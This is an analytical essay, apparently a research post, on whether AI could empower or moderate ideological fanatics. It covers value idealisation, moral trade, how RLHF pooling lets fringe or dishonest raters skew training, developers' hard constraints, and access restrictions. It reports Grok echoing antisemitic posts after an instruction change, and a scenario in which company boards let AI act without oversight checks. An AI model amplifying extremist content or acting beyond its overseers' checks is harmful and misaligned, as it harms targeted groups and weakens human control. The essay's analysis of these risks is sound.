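The change that could remove a fanatic's hatred is becoming the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

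Such predictions can go wrong, so Yudkowsky proposes tracking three warning signs. *Spread* is high when the prediction could come out many ways, *muddle* when a person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* when today's Fred would find the result hard to understand. As these grow, the AI should quickly become reluctant to carry out an extrapolated wish, but it should still listen to an extrapolated warning. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely and visibly.

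### Why fanaticism might dissolve

Many fanatical aims depend on false beliefs. Someone who wants to drive out a minority because he believes it poisons the wells loses his stated reason when he learns that the water is clean. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics often blame nearly all their problems on the group they hate, partly out of paranoia. Fear and rivalry also help such movements grow. In Germany, the Communists and Nazis together won 13 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 56 per cent by 1933, as each side's street violence provoked more from the other. Voters who supported either party out of fear might have supported neither if they had felt safe.

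The boldest defence of idealisation is Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). Habryka asks what Putin would do with the world if he had everything he wanted, could make himself wiser and no longer had to hold on to Russia. Habryka claims that the result would probably be good, and much better than an empty universe or one shaped by the extrapolated wishes of an animal or a present-day chatbot. He doesn't assume that all minds come to agree as they get wiser.

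One of Habryka's reasons is that a dictator has to pay off cronies and crush rivals to survive, whatever he would personally like, so much of his cruelty would serve no purpose once his position was secure. Habryka also thinks the struggle for power selects mainly for competence, and that people everywhere exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are. Putin has friends, presumably loves some people and shares most humans' sense of beauty, so Habryka expects him to want a world full of flourishing people.

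Vengeful hatred is usually aimed at particular people. A ruler might torture a thousand enemies forever, which Habryka concedes would be pretty bad, but wanting to fill the galaxies with trillions of copies of them would be much stranger. He also doubts that much suffering would be a by-product of other aims. For instance, the most efficient source of meat would be a mass of cells without a mind.

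In the discussion below the post, Habryka put his confidence about Putin at over 90 per cent, and the chance that Putin wants to torture people for its own sake at about 3 per cent. These are guesses, and he and his critics disagree partly about ethics. One critic would prefer no future to a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka thinks enough happiness could outweigh the torture.

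Other critics doubted that reflection would remove cruelty. Thane Ruthenis gave the example of religious zealots who want people to burn in hell. Habryka replied that someone who knew everything would need a very strong commitment to go on believing in hell. Ruthenis answered that a zealot may have come to see hell as part of a just world, whatever God wants, and could still want it to exist after losing his faith. More knowledge might not remove this wish, since facts can't contradict it.

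Another commenter imagined a man who hates someone called Bob so much that the hatred controls how he reflects. He realises that if he became kinder, Bob would suffer less, so he makes sure he doesn't. Zach Stein-Perlman thought it more likely that Putin would never reflect properly. Habryka doubted this could last for centuries, since Putin plainly values intelligence and would have to make an effort to stay the same. But someone can become much cleverer without ever questioning what he wants.

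Putin is a weak test of whether fanatics would give up their values if they knew more and reflected longer. Habryka accepts that a few minds might ruin the future through fanatical dedication to a belief system, but says such dedication is incompatible with actively holding power. The historical record contradicts this. Althaus and co-authors point out that Hitler, Lenin and Mao had all shown fanatical certainty and called for violence years before they took power.

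### Why a fanatic might not want to know

Althaus and co-authors think that fanatics often want most of all to be proved right. When reality contradicts their beliefs, they try to change reality. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. A person who believes that God has already revealed the whole truth may consider it heresy to suggest that further knowledge could improve on it. If he became more like the person he wishes he were, he might be more devout and unyielding.

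The same difficulty arises with cruelty that isn't ideological. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes between people who would remove their sadistic or psychopathic urges if they could and people who approve of these urges and regard empathy as a weakness. If people in the second group became who they wished to be, they would lose any empathy they still had.

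Althaus and co-authors imagine that in 2040 the leader of a theocratic state gets control of a superintelligent AI that serves his idealised wishes. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorism around the world. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. Althaus and co-authors ask whether an AI acting in his interests would put him through this or would reshape the world to match his beliefs.

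This example is more troubling for an AI that looks after its user's feelings than for Yudkowsky's proposal. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what a better-informed version of the ruler would choose. It could do this without telling the ruler himself anything, so the pain the truth would cause him would be no reason to leave that version's beliefs uncorrected. However, the informed version might still choose to punish heretics, or might ask the AI to keep the actual ruler comfortable in a world arranged to fit his false beliefs.

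People who aren't fanatics can also be indifferent to evidence. Althaus and co-authors, citing Pennycook and colleagues (2020), write that around 20 per cent of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence. In the cited work, 19.2 per cent of participants scored below the midpoint of a scale, so on average they leaned towards disagreeing with statements that, for example, people should always consider evidence against their beliefs. In the World Values Survey, 30 per cent of Americans said they would side with their religion if science contradicted it. Over half of respondents in Iran and over 90 per cent in Pakistan agreed that "whenever science and religion conflict, religion is always right".

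People who say that religion is always right usually believe that their religion is true, so they expect complete knowledge to confirm it. Their answers therefore don't show that they would reject the truth if they had it. But the surveys do suggest that many people would refuse if an AI asked for permission to revise their deepest beliefs.

### How the procedure shapes the answer

One of Habryka's critics objected that "Putin's CEV" has no definite meaning, because nobody has defined the procedure mathematically and different procedures could turn the same man into very different people. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2004, joking that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves and call the result Fred's volition.

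The order in which a person learns things can change what they conclude. Suppose a ruler persecutes a minority for poisoning wells and also believes that anyone who defends them is a liar. If the AI first shows him a chemist's report that clears the minority, he may decide that the chemist is lying and stop trusting chemistry. If it first teaches him to test water, he may discover the truth for himself. An AI could try many orders and rely only on the conclusions he reaches in nearly all of them. Where his conclusions differ, Yudkowsky would call the disagreement "spread", and the AI should hold back.

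The result also depends on which version of the person decides what to keep. In the 2004 proposal, the AI checks whether Fred wants a desire to count before it works out his volition. If today's zealot makes that decision, he can discard his doubts and his pity before he has learned anything, whereas a better-informed zealot may discard his hatred instead. Fred gave up the murder because he already wished to be free of hatred, but the same step would make a prison guard crueller if he were ashamed of pitying his prisoners.

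Many people have wishes they don't want to act on. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky describes a fantasy in which Hitler suffers as if in the fires of hell, but insists he would never want to carry it out. Althaus and co-authors attribute this restraint to Sapolsky's knowledge of the causes of human behaviour, but they doubt that such knowledge would restrain everyone.

The result could also depend on the people someone reflects with. Approval of Stalin in Russian polls rose from 28 per cent in 2012 to 63 per cent in 2023, and Althaus and co-authors think state propaganda contributed. A simulated Russian who had "grown up farther together" with propagandists might be more fanatical than the real person.

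Finally, the designers have to decide what happens if a person refuses to listen. Yudkowsky considers a version of Fred who won't discuss the possibility that the diamond is in box B, yet would be indignant if he found box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this volition muddled, and a muddled wish has less influence. But a zealot who refuses to listen and fully accepts the consequences isn't muddled.

Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because we are bad at predicting each other and too fond of meddling. An AI that followed this rule would leave fanatics as they are, while one that ignored it would serve an imagined version of the fanatic whom the real one would disown. Althaus and co-authors suggest that some fanatics might agree to learn more if somebody told them that, assuming they are right, knowledge can only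 vindicate them. But they add that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into their existing beliefs.

A fanatic who controls the AI would choose the procedure for reflecting on his values himself. Althaus and co-authors recount Yudkowsky's speculation that terrorists wise enough to build a safe superintelligence might also be humble enough to give everyone a say and let it idealise their values. They reply that a group could steal or adapt the technology without acquiring that humility.

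### What the evidence on changing minds can show

Habryka objects that Althaus and co-authors' definition of fanaticism describes almost nobody. He thinks most people with extreme beliefs hold them because those around them do, and mellow when their surroundings change. Some monks and nuns quit Aum Shinrikyo after an election campaign exposed them to ordinary life again, which fits his view. Ku Klux Klan membership also fell from 3–5 million in the 1920s to perhaps 3,000–6,000 today, though the early members could all have died without changing their minds. However, some Japanese soldiers refused to surrender for decades after the Second World War.

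People who have left extremist movements show that leaving is possible, but not what share of fanatics would leave. Those who join a deradicalisation programme may already have had doubts, and a prisoner who hopes for early release has a reason to say that he has changed. Many also give up violence for reasons such as tiredness or starting a family, while keeping the belief behind it. The people who stay may never have heard a good argument from anyone they trust, so their persistence doesn't prove that they would keep their values if they knew more and reflected longer.

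Costello and colleagues (2024), whom Althaus and co-authors cite, tested the effect of information more directly. They found that conversations with the AI model GPT-4 could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers, partly because the model had enough detailed information about the theories to offer convincing counter-arguments. This suggests that entrenched beliefs can respond to evidence, which matters for fanaticism because conspiracy theories often give people reasons to hate a group.

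However, a conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, and someone can stop believing that a minority runs the banks but still hate that minority. Participants in such experiments have also agreed to talk, which the most closed-minded people might not do, and participants don't usually risk their family, income or salvation by changing their minds. Becoming less confident in a belief is a much smaller change than giving up the values one has built a life around. And an AI that can argue people out of a false belief may also be able to argue them into one, so persuasion alone doesn't show that someone has moved towards the truth.

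In a more informative experiment, researchers would correct the false beliefs behind people's hatred of a group, then ask them months later whether they still wanted the group to suffer. Habryka's optimism would gain support if the hatred usually faded, while Ruthenis would seem closer to the truth if people mostly found new reasons for it. With either result, researchers could only extrapolate to what someone would want after a thousand years of reflection.

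On this evidence, idealisation would probably moderate many followers of fanatical movements, but there is no reason to expect it to moderate all of them. If it moderated 99 per cent of the 500 million to 1 billion fanatics whom Althaus and co-authors estimate, 5 to 10 million would remain, or about one person in a thousand. Habryka thinks Althaus and co-authors overestimate the number of people who really fit the description by a factor of at least a thousand, which would mean at most a million fanatics before any idealisation. Either group would have a negligible effect on a majority vote, but could be dangerous in a bargain that gives small groups power over people who fear them.

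### When idealised values can still bargain

If some people remain fanatics after reflection, others may still be able to reach agreements with them. EA Forum's *Moral trade* defines moral trade as an exchange between people with different moral views that each side considers an improvement. In its example, Greg cares more about animals and Paul cares more about poverty, so Greg can donate to an anti-poverty charity in return for Paul becoming a vegetarian. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups competing for power can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

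In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare two ways humanity might deliberately reach a nearly ideal future. In the first, most people come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. In the second, only some people do, and they trade with the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the second is more likely. It doesn't require fanatics to give up their values, but they must be willing to trade.

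How much both sides can gain depends on whether their values are what Moorhouse and MacAskill call *resource-compatible*, meaning that the same resources can satisfy both. For example, if some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could agree to build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Suppose two equally strong groups could fight a war over the future that would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 40 per cent of the future from fighting and 50 per cent from dividing it peacefully. If each values a shared society at 90 per cent of its own ideal, building that society is far better for both than fighting or dividing the future.

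No shared society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, because Nazi ideology requires that there be no Jews. Someone who considers anything short of total victory worthless will prefer a 50 per cent chance of winning a war to a guaranteed half of the future. Althaus and co-authors add that fanatics often regard compromise as a betrayal, and that many object to almost everything other people might want to do, from listening to music to reading most books. But a sect that only wants to live strictly among willing believers is easy to accommodate, provided its members can leave.

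People who value others' suffering are harder to trade with than people who are merely selfish. Suppose the cheapest way of training AI systems made the systems suffer, and a selfish owner would lose 1 per cent of what he values by switching to a kinder method. Altruists could offer him 2 per cent to switch, and both sides would gain. If the owner enjoyed the suffering and it made up half of everything he valued, they would have to offer him at least half.

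Threats can make trade worse than no trade. If a group can demand concessions for not doing what others most fear, it has a reason to find out what that is and prepare to do it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that, unless somebody prevents threats, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing, partly because some groups would carry out their threats. It adds that a majority or a small ruling group might forbid trade altogether.

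According to Althaus and co-authors, MacAskill has also discussed the risk that people might change their own preferences to get better terms in a bargain, for instance by learning to value suffering. An AI that could read people's minds might be able to ignore preferences they had adopted for this purpose. It could not dismiss a sincere fanatic's preferences on the same grounds, because he wanted his enemies to suffer before any bargaining began.

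## How do today's training methods and written rules treat extreme values?

Nobody has built an AI that carries out humanity's combined wishes. Today's chatbots mostly do what their users ask, within limits set by their developers. Without those limits, a chatbot would give each person more power to pursue whatever they already wanted, including people whose values lie at either extreme.

Suppose 99 villagers each plant ten trees a year and one arsonist burns a hundred, so the forest gains 890 trees. If AI makes everyone ten times as effective, the forest gains 8,900, and the village is better off even though the arsonist does ten times as much damage. But if the larger fire destroys the whole forest, the extra planting doesn't help.

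The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power need not make society safer, even if nobody wants to cause destruction. In one of his scenarios, companies put faithful AI systems in charge. At first each board checks regularly that its AI is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop running their companies this way, but none dares to stop alone. One critic asked why an AI that served its board wouldn't raise the problem. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to move too fast for such conversations. He wants developers to build AIs that fit into society, meaning that people other than the user can see what the AIs are doing and that it is fair.

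*The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* adds that people with early access to powerful AI might fight over resources, and that such a fight would favour whoever will do anything to win. A commenter replied that this is ordinary misuse, which society already tries to prevent, and that some very powerful people use their wealth to help others. The worry is more serious if a few people get the technology long before everyone else.

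### How many raters become one score

Developers also shape a model before any user sees it. A standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works roughly like this:

1. The model writes two answers to a question, and a human rater picks the better one.
2. The developer pools the choices of many raters, usually ignoring who made which.
3. A second model learns to give every answer a score *r*. It predicts that raters will prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))). Equal scores mean 50 per cent, and a lead of one point means 73 per cent.
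4. The developer trains the original model to write high-scoring answers without straying too far from how it wrote before.

Raters may disagree strongly about an answer, but it gets only one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. Suppose leaving the grants out benefits 80 per cent of users by 1 unit each and harms the other 20 per cent by 100 units each, because they miss the money. The omission does 25 times as much harm as good, but it gets the higher score because 80 per cent of raters prefer it.

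Now suppose the 20 per cent are zealots who would gain 100 each from an answer that insults people they hate. The same method leaves the insult out. A single comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much or why, so the training treats the zealots and the poor students alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues regret that the students' strong preference is lost, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

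They prove that when there are more than two possible answers, the scores rank them by *Borda count*. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. In pooled ratings, an answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other answers. A rater who loves an answer can only put it first, so intense likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of people's utilities.

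### How far the result can fall short

Ratings carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people who barely care choose inconsistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much of this information training preserves. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility people get from the trained model. A number β describes how reliably raters choose the option they prefer.

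Suppose a fifth of raters get 1 unit of utility from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The rest get 0.1 from every answer except A. If β is 5, the people who love A choose it 99.3 per cent of the time, while the lukewarm majority choose against it only 62 per cent of the time. A therefore wins half its comparisons:

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

Every other answer also wins half its comparisons, so the ratings give no reason to choose A. But A is worth 0.2 to the average person and the others only 0.08, which makes the distortion about 2.5.

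In this example, 20 per cent of people tie with the other 80 per cent because they care ten times as much. However, they have almost reached the limit of their influence. If they cared a million times as much, they would choose A 100 per cent of the time instead of 99.3 per cent, and A's share of wins would hardly change. This limit restrains fanatics, but it also gives too little weight to the strong preferences of poor students.

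Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2 when β is large. An alternative to RLHF called *Nash learning* reaches this limit by looking for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning when the model can choose any answer, and far higher when the model has to stay close to how it wrote before.

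In their proof of this last result, a tiny minority can determine which answer the model learns to give. Suppose nearly everyone gets 1 unit from an expert's answer, 0.1 from a dull one and nothing from a sectarian one. Three raters in 10,000 get 1 unit from the sectarian answer and nothing from the others. The developer almost always asks raters to compare an answer with the expert's, which the model itself can hardly ever match. With β at 10, the sectarian answer wins about 3.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with the expert's, nearly all because of those three raters. The dull answer wins about 2.7. The sectarian answer therefore scores higher than the dull one, and the model learns to give it, although the dull answer is worth over 300 times as much on average.

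This requires an extreme mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can write. Gölz and colleagues don't determine how badly RLHF can do when the two match. Still, the example shows that pooling ratings doesn't always protect the majority from a fringe.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that pooled training affects people, on average, as if the model picked a random rater for each question and followed that person's choice. Their proof assumes that people's wishes take a simple mathematical form and that raters and users face the same mix of questions. If one rater in a hundred is a fanatic, about one answer in a hundred then follows a fanatic's wishes. If the developer pushes the model to give the top-scoring answer every time, this share usually falls to zero.

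If a model follows a fanatic's values in one per cent of its answers, that is harmless when people ask how to word an email. But if a million people ask it how to spread a disease, it will help 10,000 of them.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

A developer can record how much people disagree about an answer instead of reducing their views to one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on ratings in which some people judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. A scoring model trained on the combined ratings preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25 per cent of the *jailbreaks* they tested, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. When they replaced each answer's score with a range of possible scores and judged the answer by the bottom of its range, the share fell to 13 per cent. The model's accuracy in judging helpfulness fell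 only from 68 to 66 per cent.

These were 2023 models, but the idea applies more widely. Judging an answer by its lowest plausible score gives whoever dislikes it most something close to a veto. That is useful when those people are the likely victims of a crime, but less so when they are zealots who object to any favourable mention of another religion.

Different people can also get different answers. In the simplest example in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), half the users like only one answer and half like only another. Any policy that ignores a user's group satisfies people half the time on average, while one that takes the group into account can satisfy everyone. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method for many overlapping groups and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, distortion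 averaged 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under Nash learning.

Personalisation measures only the satisfaction of the people who receive the answers. This harms nobody else when each group gets the coffee it prefers, but if a sect prefers advice on driving out its neighbours, the neighbours suffer. Personalisation therefore brings back the problem of an AI that simply serves each user.

### Raters who misreport

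Borda counts reward a particular kind of lie. Imagine a hundred raters and three summaries of a religious dispute: a neutral one, one written by a sect, and nonsense. Sixty raters prefer the neutral summary, then the sect's, then the nonsense. The other forty belong to the sect and prefer its summary, then the neutral one, then the nonsense. If the sect's members pretend to find the neutral summary even worse than the nonsense, their own summary wins:

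| Summary | Average share of comparisons won if all are honest | If the sect's members lie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 60% |
| Sect's | 70% | 70% |
| Nonsense | 0% | 20% |

With three summaries, the sect needs just over a third of the raters. With ten summaries, eight of them nonsense, it needs just over a tenth, and with a hundred, just over 1 per cent. The majority can defeat the trick by pretending to like the sect's summary least, but moderate people may not bother. Real training generalises across many different questions, so these thresholds are only an illustration.

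If a training method estimates the strength of each rater's preferences and averages them, a single dishonest rater can badly distort the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for one such method. A rater who disagrees with all the others pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. In the worst case, this changes the model so much that almost all the possible benefit is lost.

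A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method for *k* raters can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare, or 1 per cent with a hundred raters. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

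One proposed compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, so one person's exaggeration hardly moves the result. Raters still have a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each of them supplies more data. The method gets close to the best result only with many raters and a lot of data. It also assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, which may be unrealistic.

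Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that settle each question by a vote and count only which side each person is on. This makes exaggeration useless, but it has the defect of majority voting described earlier, and in the worst case almost all the possible welfare is lost. The loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

To protect minorities with intense preferences, researchers also tried setting a floor below which no one's welfare may fall. Among 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers, a stricter floor lowered average welfare, and most of the drop came from satisfying a few people whose wishes left everyone else much worse off. A floor protects someone who suffers because heretics are happy in the same way as someone who loses a kidney, so a strict enough floor could again let fanatics make demands on everybody.

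All this is theory about what misreporting could do, and a rater has to understand how the company combines ratings before he can exploit the method. Developers could try paying raters to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions payment schemes that reward truthful opinions when nobody can check them, but money may not sway a rater with ideological motives.

A developer can also leave out raters whose answers look suspicious, but this changes whose values count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Careless answers can affect the result as much as extreme ones, as they can in opinion polls.

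Whether to remove an unusual rater depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent the public. If raters stand in for the designers, an outlier has probably made a mistake. If they provide evidence, the outlier may have noticed something the others missed. If they represent the public, removing the outlier denies that person a vote.

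### Rules that no majority can change

Companies also write down how a model should behave, regardless of what its raters or users prefer. The philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote much of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave. According to The Decoder, a news site, Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data. The constitution relies mostly on Claude's good judgement and sets only a few rigid rules, called *hard constraints*.

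One hard constraint forbids giving significant help with a biological weapons attack. Others cover chemical and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, damaging cyberweapons, sexual material involving children, and attempts to kill or disempower most of humanity.

In other cases Anthropic wants Claude to weigh benefits against harms, including harms to people outside the conversation. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and how many people it would affect. Claude usually can't verify who is asking, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might send the same message. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. If the answer could do little damage, it can help even when most senders mean harm. This applies the earlier arithmetic of *p* and *N* to each request.

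A hard constraint would still forbid instructions for making nerve gas even if 95 per cent of raters came to like them, whereas training on pooled ratings would favour them. If a model instead counted mass death as an enormous loss to be weighed against others, someone could convince it to help with a plague now to prevent a worse one later. Anthropic avoids this by making the constraints apply only to Claude's own actions. Claude must never help with a plague, but it doesn't have to do whatever it takes to prevent one. It can therefore always satisfy every constraint by refusing, however much a fanatic says is at stake.

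Absolute limits make a model refuse some honest people, such as a vaccine researcher whose question is too close to one about a weapon. They also preserve the mistakes of the people who write them. If a company in 1850 had made respect for property an absolute limit, its machine would never have helped a slave escape. This is a reason to keep the list of limits short and restrict it to acts that nearly everyone condemns.

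Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. People seizing power have needed human helpers who could refuse, and Anthropic hopes to preserve that restraint. To judge whether a gain in power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it involves fraud, force or evading constitutional limits, whether courts, elections and the press can still check the people who gain it, and whether they act openly. These criteria will be hardest to apply to a movement that dismantles a democracy in small steps, because drafting one emergency decree can look like ordinary government work.

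OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) has similar limits, called red-line principles. Nobody may use OpenAI's models to facilitate genocide, torture, terrorism, child abuse or the creation of biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The principles also prohibit using the models to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life, which covers some of what someone planning a coup might want the models to do.

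Outside these limits, OpenAI is more reluctant than Anthropic to let its models judge what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models decided which instructions to obey on that basis, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This reluctance leaves more room for users with unusual but harmless values, but also for harmful requests that no specific rule covers. For those requests, Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement, and therefore on the people who shaped it.

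### When the developer's instructions cause the problem

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without new ratings or training, by changing the instructions it receives before each conversation. One such change went wrong at Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

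xAI apologised a few days later and blamed a change that had been live for about 16 hours. The new instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. The explanation is the company's own, but it fits the earlier picture of an AI as an amplifier. An extremist who would otherwise have reached his own followers got the same message repeated by one of the best-known accounts on the network.

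A few lines in the instructions a company gives its model can affect every reply at once, while a rater with extreme values has to outvote or outwit thousands of others. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and xAI said somebody had changed its instructions without permission. Controlling these instructions is therefore more like being able to commit a single irreversible act than like having one vote among many, except that the company can undo the change within hours.

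In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use such instructions in its own products to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. A similar commitment from xAI would not have prevented the July incident if, as xAI's account suggests, it didn't intend the result.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends making AIs less fanatical by guiding their character towards wisdom and benevolence. To test whether this had worked, researchers could give a model instructions like xAI's and a series of hateful posts, then check for the three features of fanatical values: whether it no longer admits that it may be wrong, describes a whole group as evil, or approves of violence. This would be a better test than politely asking the model about its values, because Grok's behaviour depended on its instructions and on the posts it was answering.

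## Which safeguards could stop a fanatical minority, and what would they cost?

Someone who wants to use AI to kill a great many people has to obtain a capable model, get it to help him, obtain materials and prepare without being stopped. His attack then has to do damage that others can't contain. A safeguard can block him at any of these steps. The threat of prison may not stop him at any of them, because, as Bostrom argues, no punishment would deter the people in his "apocalyptic residual". The most important safeguards therefore have to work on people who don't care what happens to them afterwards.

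### Restricting the strongest models

An AI company can keep a model's most dangerous abilities from the public and still sell the rest. Under *tiered access*, ordinary customers get a version that refuses dangerous requests, while people or organisations the company has vetted get a version that refuses fewer of them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their models' strongest cyber and biological capabilities.

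Tiered access reduces the number of people who can act. If one person in a million would misuse a model and 100 million people can use it, about a hundred of them are dangerous. If the company instead admits only a thousand organisations with 50 users each, the chance that any of those 50,000 people is dangerous is about 5 per cent. But a restricted programme also attracts people who want the restricted capabilities. If that raised the rate to one dangerous user in 100,000, the chance would be 39 per cent, so the company has to check users as well as limit their number.

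When a company restricts its full model to vetted users, the burden falls mostly on honest people without strong credentials. A security researcher at a small charity may need the full model as much as a bank does, but the bank can more easily prove that it is respectable. The company also decides who counts as trustworthy, and a rejected applicant may have nobody to appeal to.

How long a restriction lasts depends largely on *open-weight* models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without a company watching and retrain it to stop refusing requests. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about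 the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The gap is somewhat larger in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These figures depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private test results and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that held for Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be closer to eight. However, people who run private tests on open models sometimes rent them from other companies, and a poorly run copy would exaggerate the gap. Interconnects, which says the gap on Epoch's index has been three to seven months since the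 Chinese model DeepSeek R1, objects that standardised tests use very simple software. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate programs, and a competent attacker would use those too.

None of these figures measures how much a model helps with biological weapons. We also can't predict from an average gap when an open model will become capable enough to be dangerous.

Restriction therefore mainly delays attackers, and the delay is most useful if defenders get the restricted model first. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders start using it at once, and attackers have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. The table uses invented repair times to show how many months a system stays exposed.

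| Time needed to fix the system | Everyone gets the model at once | Defenders get it 4 months early | Defenders get it 7 months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 years | 24 | 20 | 17 |

A large cloud company might finish the repairs in a month, but a hospital with old scanners might need years, so a few months' head start would hardly help it. If nobody knows how to fix a weakness, the delay only postpones the danger.

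Theft could also end the head start early. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites an analysis by the research institute RAND, which concluded that AI companies are not prepared for the most capable attackers, such as states. Even strict security can fail. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, took strong precautions, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed comprehensive designs to the Soviet Union.

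Developers of open-weight models could agree to hold back the dangerous ones. But any one developer can publish a model, and nobody can take it back, so the most permissive developer is a free driver who sets the level of access for the whole world. Holding models back would also hurt people who use open-weight models to do research that a company would not permit, to keep private data on their own machines, or to avoid depending on a supplier who could cut them off.

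### Controlling materials and machines

Objects are usually harder to copy than information. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that anyone who had the plutonium would find a crude bomb alarmingly simple to make. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Nielsen thinks it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium and that an international treaty controls its distribution. Although the knowledge has been spreading for decades, no terrorist group is known to have built such a bomb.

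For biology, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. An attacker with an excellent AI adviser would still have to get an order past one of these companies. Honest laboratories would face delays and depend on a few suppliers who could raise their prices. The safeguard works only when a weapon requires a scarce ingredient, so it would have failed against the easy nuclear bombs Bostrom imagines, which could be made from widely available materials.

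Advanced chips are the scarce material for AI. Althaus and co-authors think computing power is perhaps the easiest ingredient of AI progress to monitor, and they want to minimise fanatical regimes' access to it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Other proposals would make smuggling harder or let officials verify a chip's location. Althaus and co-authors admit that export controls are controversial because they may increase tensions between the two countries or push China to develop its own chips faster.

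Chip controls can more easily stop a fanatical state from training a leading model than stop a small group from running a model somebody else trained. Training takes an enormous number of chips in one place, which officials can find. Running a finished model may take a few machines, or an account rented under a false name.

### Making attacks do less damage

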